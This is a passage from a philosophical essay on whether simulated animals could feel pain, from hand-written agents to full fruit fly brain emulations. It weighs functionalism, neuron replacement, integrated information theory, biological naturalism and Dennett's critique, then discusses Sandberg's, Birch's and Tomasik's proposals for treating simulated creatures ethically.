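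Dung also calls for better tests and borrows two from animal research. One uses masking, in which a second image shown just after the first keeps people from consciously seeing the first. In humans, some kinds of learning, such as linking two events separated by a delay, seem to need conscious perception. If masking also disrupted several of these abilities together in an animal or a machine, while leaving other abilities intact, that would be evidence of consciousness.

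The other comes from an experiment in which humans and rhesus monkeys had to find a target on a screen after a cue that always appeared on the opposite side. When the cue lasted 250 milliseconds, they learned to look the other way and found the target faster, but a cue of 17 or 33 milliseconds made them slower. The humans reported seeing the longer cues but not the shorter ones. A machine that showed the same reversal without being designed to would be behaving like a conscious human in a detail that few designers would think to copy.

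Dung's constraint rules out the worked agent and a simulated fly trained to imitate wound-guarding. It is more favourable to a simulated fly that learned to walk and feed, then began to guard an injured leg without being rewarded for it. It is also more favourable to an untrained connectome model such as Muñoz Arias's fly, whose varied responses to touch did not come from a written rule. Those responses are not tests for consciousness, but a modeller could try Dung's tests on such a fly.

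A pass would still be hard to interpret. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that researchers have to calibrate behavioural tests against known cases, and there is no confirmed case of a conscious AI. Browning and Veit's objection also applies. Masking separates conscious from unconscious processing in humans, but a machine without consciousness might have two ways of processing signals for some other reason.

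### Weak for animals, or sound only for animals?

The agent in the worked example loosely meets two of Birch and colleagues' criteria, but almost nobody thinks it feels pain. The two obvious responses to this each have a drawback.

One response is that the criteria are weak, for animals as much as for programs. The worm supports this view, because it makes trade-offs with a circuit hardly more complicated than the agent's rule. Someone who takes this view should be less confident that crabs and bees feel pain. But Birch and colleagues never treated any single criterion as sufficient, and the agent meets even these two only if we ignore most of what crabs and bees do. A stricter reading of "flexible" would exclude the agent, though a designer who knew of that reading might write a program that meets it.

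The other response is that the criteria are sound for animals, but only because animals share ancestors and nervous systems with us. Browning and Veit defend a view of this kind. If two related species behave alike and have similar brains, the behaviour probably has a similar cause. A program shares no ancestors with us, so the inference doesn't apply to it. Tye would object that brains vary a great deal among animals, and we don't usually treat that as a reason to deny that they have experiences.

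This response may also weaken the inference for some animals more than its supporters want. As Browning and Veit accept, the more distantly an animal is related to us, the less its ancestry supports the inference. Our last common ancestor with crabs and insects lived more than 500 million years ago. The lists of criteria are most useful for these distant relatives, since hardly anyone needs a list to decide whether dogs feel pain.

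The strength of a criterion as evidence of pain depends on how likely the behaviour would be without pain, which differs from case to case. A hand-written program would almost certainly show the behaviour without feeling anything, so the behaviour is almost no evidence of pain. This is less certain for a crab, although evolution favours animals that avoid harm whether or not they feel pain. Trade-offs are therefore only moderate evidence of pain in crabs, and evidence about how a crab makes them would help.

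Nobody wrote the responses of a simulated fly that runs on a real connectome; they come from wiring copied from a fly. If the simulated fly flees from heat, that mainly shows that the modellers copied the relevant circuits well enough. It is almost no new evidence about whether flies feel pain. If flies don't feel pain, there is no reason to think the copy does. Even if they do, copying the circuits may not copy the feeling, and we can't find out whether it does by watching the simulated fly.

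## Whether a simulation that copied the mechanism would feel pain

Suppose modellers scan a fruit fly and emulate its whole nervous system, including the neuropeptides and gap junctions that current models leave out, and give it an accurate simulated body. When the simulated fly steps on a hot patch, activity spreads from its heat-sensing neurons along the same routes as in the original fly, and it runs away for the same reasons. The simulation meets every grade on the scale of faithfulness, and it runs on an ordinary computer.

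The simulated fly can feel pain only if real flies do and the simulation preserves whatever gives them pain. Philosophers have argued mainly about the second condition. They usually consider simulations of people, because nobody doubts that people feel pain, so some of their arguments need changes before they apply to a fly.

### Functionalism

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), describes functionalism as roughly the view that consciousness depends on what a system does, not on what it is made of. What a system does includes what happens inside it. Functionalists define pain by its causal role: injury causes it, and it causes an animal to attend to the injury, want relief and learn from what happened. Block's imaginary fly, which looks up every movement in a table, has no inner state with this role, so most functionalists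 would deny that it feels pain. If a real fly has such a state, the full emulation has one too, because the states of the two nervous systems correspond one to one.

The emulation has little in common with a fly except its computations. The argument therefore depends on computational functionalism, the stronger view that the right computations are enough for consciousness. Seth uses "computation" to mean manipulating symbols according to a finite set of rules, as digital computers do.

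The view is appealing partly because Marr's cash register really adds, even though it has no brain. If pain also depends only on what a system does, a computer could feel pain too.

Functionalists still have to decide how much of pain's functional role a state must fill to count as pain. The agent's sensitivity number in the worked example fills only a small part of that role, and Muehlhauser, though a functionalist, doesn't think his game character feels anything.

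### Replacing a fly's neurons one at a time

The best-known argument for functionalism comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons with silicon chips, one by one. Mandik's *Robot Pain* adapts the argument to pain. Each chip receives and sends the same signals as the neuron it replaces. The chip can differ from the neuron in ways that neighbouring cells don't respond to.

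For a fly's brain, the argument might go like this:

1. The original fly feels pain when it steps on the hot patch.
2. A chip can have all the effects on other cells that a neuron has.
3. So a fly with chips in place of all its neurons has the same functional organisation as before, and behaves the same way.
4. If the chip fly felt nothing, its pain must have vanished at a single replacement or faded over many.
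5. Neither is believable.
6. So the chip fly feels pain.
7. A computer that did the work of all the chips would feel pain too.

Step 1 is an assumption about flies, and some biologists reject it, as described below.

Step 2 may be false. In the worm, the neuron RID releases peptides that affect cells it barely connects with, so its replacement would have to release them too. *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, which introduces an interview with Seth, mentions that some neurons also interact with metabolism. A chip that could do all this might have to be very like a living cell, in which case we could learn little about silicon from the argument. Still, a chip that left out something other cells respond to would probably change the fly's behaviour, so we might detect the omission in tests.

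Step 3 follows from step 2 as long as small errors don't build up, and step 4 covers the possibilities. Step 5 is harder to defend. It would be strange if the fly's pain depended on a single neuron, say the 70,000th, when replacing it changed nothing else. Chalmers argues that if the pain faded gradually, a person halfway through the process would sincerely report agony while feeling only a mild ache. He finds it implausible that someone whose reasoning was sound could be so badly mistaken about their own experience.

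This reply doesn't work for a fly. As far as anyone knows, flies make no judgements about their own experiences, so a fly whose pain had faded wouldn't be mistaken about anything. A functionalist can avoid the problem by starting with people and arguing that if functional organisation determines what people feel, it presumably also determines what flies feel. The case for pain in a simulated fly then rests on an intuition about people.

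Mandik's version relies on the premise that if it seems to you that you are in pain, you are. He asks readers to imagine going through the operations with their pain always seeming present. But the chips guarantee only that the patient keeps saying and doing the same things. A sceptic doubts that anything would still seem painful to the patient, and imagining that it would doesn't answer the doubt.

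Brian Tomasik (2013), who writes about reducing suffering, disagrees with Chalmers about what consciousness is but accepts his example. He argues that if surgeons replaced your neurons while you were unconscious, you wouldn't be able to tell after waking up. In 2016 he added that it is hard to say what "being able to tell" requires. It can't require a spoken answer, because some people with brain damage can't speak, and neither can flies.

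Step 7 moves from a silicon fly to an emulation. A functionalist can make this change gradual too, by using radio to move each chip's calculations to a central computer. At the end, one computer works through a long list of numbers. This step fails under some theories that might allow a silicon fly to feel pain.

### Simulating and duplicating

The philosopher John Searle accepts that a machine could feel pain, since he regards the brain as a kind of machine, but he denies that running a program could be enough. In *Can Computers Think?*, he points out that if having a mind were only a matter of running the right program, a computer made of old beer cans and powered by windmills could have a mind. He argues elsewhere that we shouldn't expect simulated pain to hurt, since a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet.

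A reply in the online discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* is that a simulated calculator really does add. A simulation of a computation is another instance of that computation. The disagreement is therefore over whether pain is more like a storm or more like addition, which the storm example doesn't settle.

In *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain* (1978), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used a similar example, a simulated hurricane. He said that a hurricane program describes what hurricanes do, so nobody should expect to get wet. He distinguished programs that describe from machines that act, such as robots, but admitted in a footnote that the line can be hard to draw. One program of the time "moved" blocks around a world that existed only inside the computer, and Dennett wondered whether it was acting or describing. The same doubt applies to a simulated fly that runs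 across a simulated floor. Putting the emulated brain in a robotic fly would make it a machine that acts, though Searle would still say that the program felt nothing.

#### A person who runs the program

Searle's most famous argument imagines a person who follows written rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding any Chinese. In Mandik's version, doctors numb the person to pain. The person memorises a program for behaving as if in pain, watches for pokes and prods, and acts convincingly without feeling any pain. If a person can run the program without pain, the argument goes, running it can't be enough to produce pain.

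Mandik objects to the premise that if you don't seem to yourself to be in pain, you aren't. On some theories, people can have pains they aren't conscious of. But the original question was about felt pain, so a pain that the performer doesn't feel doesn't help answer it.

A better objection is that any pain would belong to the whole process, not to the person carrying it out. Suppose someone calculated Shiu and colleagues' brain model by hand, at one neuron a second. Updating all 127,400 neurons once would take about 35 hours, and simulating one second of the fly's life, with an update for every millisecond, would take about four years. Nobody should expect the person doing the sums to feel the fly's pain, just as nobody expects a single neuron in a fly to feel it. Memorising the rules doesn't change this, because the process could still be separate from the person's own mind.

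This objection defeats the argument but doesn't show that the process feels anything. Many people find it hard to believe that four years of arithmetic could amount to a second of pain, and functionalists have to accept that it could.

### Integrated information

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, gives a different reason to doubt that software can feel. According to the theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the physical parts of a system affect one another as a whole. Tononi measures this with a number called Φ (phi). Roughly, Φ is how much cutting the system in two would change what its present state reveals about its previous and next states, using the cut that changes this least. If signals pass through a system in only one direction, Φ is zero.

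A fly's brain has many loops, so its Φ should be above zero. The emulation has loops only in its program, but Φ depends on the computer's transistors, which affect one another in a very different pattern from the fly's neurons. The theory's supporters conclude that an ordinary computer would have little or no consciousness, whatever program it ran. The silicon fly, with a separate chip for each neuron, might keep enough of the original causal structure to feel pain. Step 7 might therefore be false under the theory, because the silicon fly could feel pain when the emulation didn't.

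The theory is hard to test. There are about 4 × 10⁹⁰ ways to divide even the worm's 302 neurons into two groups, so nobody can calculate Φ exactly for a whole nervous system. A one-way network can also reproduce the behaviour of a network with loops for a limited time. The theory implies that the network with loops may be conscious and the one-way network not, even though no test of their behaviour during that time could tell them apart.

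The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that a large, regular grid of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Most people would take this as a reason to doubt the theory, though consciousness might be very different from what people expect.

### Biological naturalism

Seth defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the idea that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He doesn't think life has to be based on carbon, and he doesn't claim to show that a conscious artefact is impossible.

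One argument that a simulation might not feel pain is that brains may do things that aren't computation. For a digital program, only the order of the steps matters, whereas neurons depend on precise timing. Brains also have continuous electric fields and chemicals that spread freely between cells. Some biological functions require particular materials, which is why a simulated stomach can't digest food.

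A digital computer can approximate continuous processes, often very closely. If electric fields matter only because they affect when neurons fire, an emulation can include their effects. They are an obstacle to the emulation feeling pain only if pain depends on the fields themselves.

Every cell in a fly uses energy to keep itself alive. Modellers could add metabolism to the emulation, but only as more numbers to compute, and the simulated cells would not use energy to stay alive. If feeling requires real metabolism, no amount of added detail would make the emulation feel pain.

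The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel divides biological naturalism into two types in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* and finds neither entirely compelling. According to one type, computers built along familiar lines can't reach some kind of functional or behavioural sophistication that consciousness needs. That objection doesn't apply to the full emulation, which by assumption does everything the fly does at the level that determines its behaviour. A biological naturalist who still denies that the emulation feels pain has to explain why the living material matters in itself.

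Seth's explanation relies partly on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2025) welcomes the biological approach but thinks relying on this theory is probably a mistake. His doubt makes sense because computer programs can also make predictions.

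Other replies question the link with life. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. An analogue circuit, for instance, has continuously varying voltages. If continuity is what matters, it follows that digital computers can't feel, but not that only living things can. *Diverse Intelligence* goes further, citing hybrids of evolved and engineered materials, and unexpected abilities in very simple systems, as reasons to doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness can be made of.

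Outside the journals, Gardels's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* (2026) presents Seth's prize-winning essay as a challenge to the idea that complex computation can produce consciousness. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* calls Seth's article probably the most developed case for biological naturalism, and notes that he is open to conscious AI that is "in some relevant sense alive". On Seth's view, a self-maintaining artificial fly would be a better candidate for pain than a perfect emulation on a laptop.

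### How much detail feeling needs

Modellers can find out how much detail a simulation needs to reproduce behaviour by leaving something out and checking whether the simulated fly still behaves like a real one. They can't use this test to find out how much detail feeling requires, because nobody can measure whether the simulated fly feels more or less pain after the change.

A simulation might need more detail to feel pain than to reproduce behaviour. If pain depends on electric fields or chemistry inside neurons, a simplified model could match every movement without feeling any. A simulation might also need less detail to feel pain. A fly's walking depends on the mechanics of its legs, its adhesive feet and the timing of its motor neurons, but pain may not depend on such things, since paralysed people can still feel it. A simulated fly that fell over at every step could therefore, in principle,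 be closer to feeling pain than one that walked perfectly.

Tomasik asks whether a simulation of his own brain would fail to count because it left out quantum physics, and whether a tiny model of his general behaviour would count even though it left out neurons. He has no precise answer, but he suspects that replacing one of the brain's classification methods with another, such as a decision tree, wouldn't matter if it worked about as well. A modeller who wants to emulate a fly would reject that change because it replaces the fly's neurons with something else.

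Dennett notes that a robot could respond specifically to the painkiller morphine without using the same chemistry as a human body. Such a robot would pass a behavioural test involving morphine, but a biological naturalist might say it lacked the chemistry that matters for pain.

### If flies have no pain to copy

Brian Key and two colleagues at the University of Queensland reject step 1 of the replacement argument. In *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, they argue that the fly's brain lacks the circuits for pain. If they are right, even a perfect copy of a fly would feel no pain.

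Key and colleagues assume that feeling a stimulus requires certain kinds of neural processing. In their view, a brain feels a stimulus only if it is aware of its own processing of that stimulus. This awareness depends on forward models, which are circuits that predict the result of a process. The models have to form a hierarchy and predict the brain's own sensory processing, which requires a particular pattern of connections. Key and colleagues conclude that the fly's nociceptive circuits don't have this pattern.

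Key and colleagues take much of their evidence from people. Soldiers with shrapnel wounds to the cerebral cortex lost particular kinds of feeling, and electrical stimulation of the cortex in awake patients also showed its role in experience. They claim that an animal needs circuits able to do the same computations as the cortex, but not necessarily a cortex. The human evidence shows that the cortex matters in people, but it doesn't show that forward models are the reason. Other researchers place the origin of feeling in the midbrain, and some of them think insects have brain regions with a similar function.

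Key and colleagues accept that their model may be deficient, that knowledge of the insect brain may be incomplete, and that they haven't proved that insects feel nothing. Their paper came out in 2021, three years before the completed map of the fly's brain. Researchers could now search that map for the connections described in the paper.

The argument is about computations, so it doesn't rule out pain in every program. An engineer could add the missing forward models to a simulated fly. The program would then meet one condition for pain that real flies don't meet, but it would be a less accurate copy of a fly.

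### Dennett's doubts about the concept of pain

Dennett's essay, which also appears in his book *Brainstorms*, has a misleading title. He ends up blaming the concept of pain, not computers.

Dennett begins by trying to satisfy an imaginary sceptic. His first program receives a typed description of an anvil falling on someone's foot, and types back that the person hops about screaming. The sceptic complains that this leaves out the pain, so Dennett adds the activity in the nerves, and then a description of the throbbing. Next he turns the program into a robot that trembles, whimpers and says where it hurts, but the sceptic still isn't satisfied.

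Dennett then draws a flow chart of what scientists knew about human pain. Signals from an injury pass through a "gate" in the spinal cord, where some nerve fibres can block the effect of others. The signals then follow two routes through the brain. A lower route, which evolved earlier, makes pain aversive, and a newer one identifies where the pain is and what it is like. On the chart, both routes lead to boxes for belief and desire. The chart can account for many odd facts, such as that rubbing a sore place helps and that a film can take your mind off a pain.

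It can also accommodate the effects of drugs, but these raise a problem for our concept of pain. Some people on morphine say that their pain is as intense as ever but no longer awful. Most of us think that pain is by nature awful and that nobody can be wrong about being in pain. At least one of these beliefs must be false if either the people on morphine are wrong about being in pain or their pain isn't awful. Dennett considers ways to keep both beliefs, but each requires giving up another, such as the belief that we can say what we believe about our own pain.

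He concludes that no theory can fit everything people ordinarily believe about pain, so no robot can satisfy such a theory. The same reasoning implies that no human could feel pain either, which he calls outrageous. He proposes that we stop treating any feature of pain as essential, and that scientists look for the brain states that normally produce pain's normal effects and call those pain. If they find a good theory, an engineer could in principle build a robot to fit it, and he writes that "thoughtful people would refrain from kicking such a robot".

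The conflict is less serious for flies, because it depends on people's beliefs about their own pain and there is no evidence that flies have such beliefs. The IASP also takes one side by defining pain as unpleasant, so someone on morphine who doesn't mind the sensation at all isn't in pain. But Dennett's warning still applies to anyone who wants a simple yes or no about whether a simulated fly feels pain, because a simulation could copy the aversion and leave out the part that locates an injury.

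*The complex composition of pain* (2020), a blog post, discusses the philosopher Jennifer Corns's related view that people do have pains but scientists would do better without the concept. The blogger replies that if the word "pain" is useful in everyday life, scientists should explain why, even if it covers several mechanisms. That seems right, and such an explanation would give modellers several mechanisms to look for instead of one.

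### Four cases compared

The table applies these views to four simulations on an ordinary digital computer. Most of the writers didn't discuss these cases, so the entries are inferences from what they say. All rows except the one for Key and colleagues are based on the assumption that real flies feel pain.

| View | Hand-written reflex agent | Trained controller | Connectome-driven fly with stand-ins | Full emulation |
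|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computational functionalism | No, unless pain's role is very simple | Only if its inner states fill pain's role | Possibly, if the stand-ins replace nothing that pain needs | Yes |
| Searle | No | No | No | No |
| Integrated information theory | Little or no experience | Little or no experience | Little or no experience | Little or no experience |
| Biological naturalism | No | No | No | No, or very unlikely |
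| Key and colleagues | No | No, unless training produced the right forward models | No | No |
| Dennett | No | Depends on a future theory of pain | Depends on a future theory of pain | Perhaps, if a good theory of pain covers flies |

The full emulation is more likely to feel pain than the reflex agent only under functionalism and Dennett's view. For Searle, all four are only programs. Under integrated information theory, the answer depends on the computer, which could be the same machine in every case.

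A functionalist also has to ask when a trained controller might feel pain. If the training penalty had anything to do with feeling, the training might matter more than the finished fly's walk across the hot patch.

Whether a connectome-driven fly could feel pain depends partly on what the stand-in does. A controller that coordinates the legs is probably irrelevant to pain. In Minnick and colleagues' learning experiment, however, the researchers supplied the punishment signal directly rather than deriving it from any simulated harm, so a functionalist has little reason to think that fly was in pain.

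### What to do without an answer

Researchers may build a good emulation before these disagreements are resolved, so some writers have proposed ways to treat simulated animals in the meantime.

#### Sandberg's principle of analogy

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes that researchers assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original animal, and treat it accordingly. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, he compares pinching a real rat's tail with pinching a simulated rat's tail while wearing virtual reality gloves. He would treat the simulated rat like the real one unless there were evidence against doing so.

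Sandberg says such evidence could include electrical activity unlike the real animal's, or the equivalent of an epileptic seizure. This could show that an emulation is inaccurate or in a state in which a real animal would be unconscious, but it can't show whether an accurate, waking emulation feels anything. A biological naturalist would say that the fact that an emulation is software is evidence that it doesn't.

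In practice, the principle requires little of a researcher simulating a fly, because laboratory rules hardly protect real invertebrates. It could require a lot of a researcher simulating a mammal. Sandberg suggests virtual painkillers, which would leave out the signals that correspond to pain. That might work in a study of vision, but it would defeat the purpose of a study of pain-avoidance.

Emulations also raise problems that animals don't. Choi's *Uploading the Mind* reports Sandberg's suggestion that destroying an emulation may be less bad if someone can restore it from a backup. But restoring an emulated fly to its state before a burn would erase only the memory, and any pain it felt would still have happened. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* includes a warning that the first conscious machines might suffer because of their defects, with nobody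 to represent them.

In *What if software could suffer?*, MercatorNet editor Michael Cook treats the principle as a reason to reject ethics based on suffering. He argues that if such an ethics leads to rights for software, it is mistaken. But if rights for software seem absurd because software can't suffer, an ethics based on suffering doesn't imply that software has rights. Cook also says that an emulated hamster would be useful for testing drugs as long as it could suffer. In fact it would be useful if it correctly predicted how real hamsters respond, whether or not it suffered.

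A reader in the online discussion *Ethics of brain emulation* complained that a draft of Sandberg's paper never defined suffering. Another reader pointed out that the draft acknowledged this and gave it as a reason for caution. The lack of a definition does justify caution, but it also makes it hard to say how much caution is enough.

#### Birch's precautions

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch calls an animal a "sentience candidate" if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility. He thinks candidates deserve precautions in proportion to the risk, and that panels of ordinary citizens, informed by experts, should decide what is proportionate. If an emulation reproduces the brain of a candidate animal and behaves as the animal does, he thinks it should be a candidate too. He also wants regulation to come before the technology, because good emulations could arrive before governments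 are ready for them.

This requires less than Sandberg's principle, because a panel could decide that an emulated fly needs less protection than a real one. It also leaves the hardest judgement to the panel. A functionalist and a biological naturalist would give the citizens opposite advice, and no experiment could show them which expert to believe.

Precautions can also do harm. If strict rules made it difficult to experiment on emulated mice, researchers might go back to real mice, which are much more likely to suffer. A sensible panel would have to compare the risk to emulated mice with the risk to real ones.

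#### Tomasik's small but nonzero concern

Sandberg and Birch are mainly concerned with copies of animals, but Tomasik (2014) argues that even characters in present-day video games may matter morally, though very slightly. He thinks sentience comes in degrees, and that the difference between a game character and an animal is one of complexity. Some characters act to protect their hit points, a number that falls when they are harmed. In *Pokémon*, for example, a character may use a turn to strengthen its defences. Tomasik suggests that if human sentience is a boulder, the sentience of these characters might be a grain of sand.

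Brian Tomasik gives more moral weight to programs that learn by reinforcement. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* argues that even someone who thinks consciousness is all or nothing should assign some probability to such programs having experiences that matter. On this view, the trained controller deserves slightly more concern than the reflex agent, and a full emulation deserves much more than either.

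Tomasik acknowledges that his criteria may be too broad. If pursuing a goal gives something moral importance, search engines and companies may matter a little too. One could even say that a metal washer hanging on a string is trying to reach the floor. Critics also object that game characters can't monitor their own states in the way consciousness seems to require. Tomasik accepts that self-monitoring is relevant, but compares requiring it to caring only about a manager and not about the workers.

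A more practical difficulty is that nobody knows how small the concern should be. If a simple simulated fly mattered a millionth as much as a real one, a billion copies would together matter as much as a thousand real flies. If it mattered a trillionth as much, the billion copies would together matter a thousandth as much as one real fly. Tomasik gives no way to choose between these figures, so his view can justify almost any amount of concern about large numbers of simple agents.
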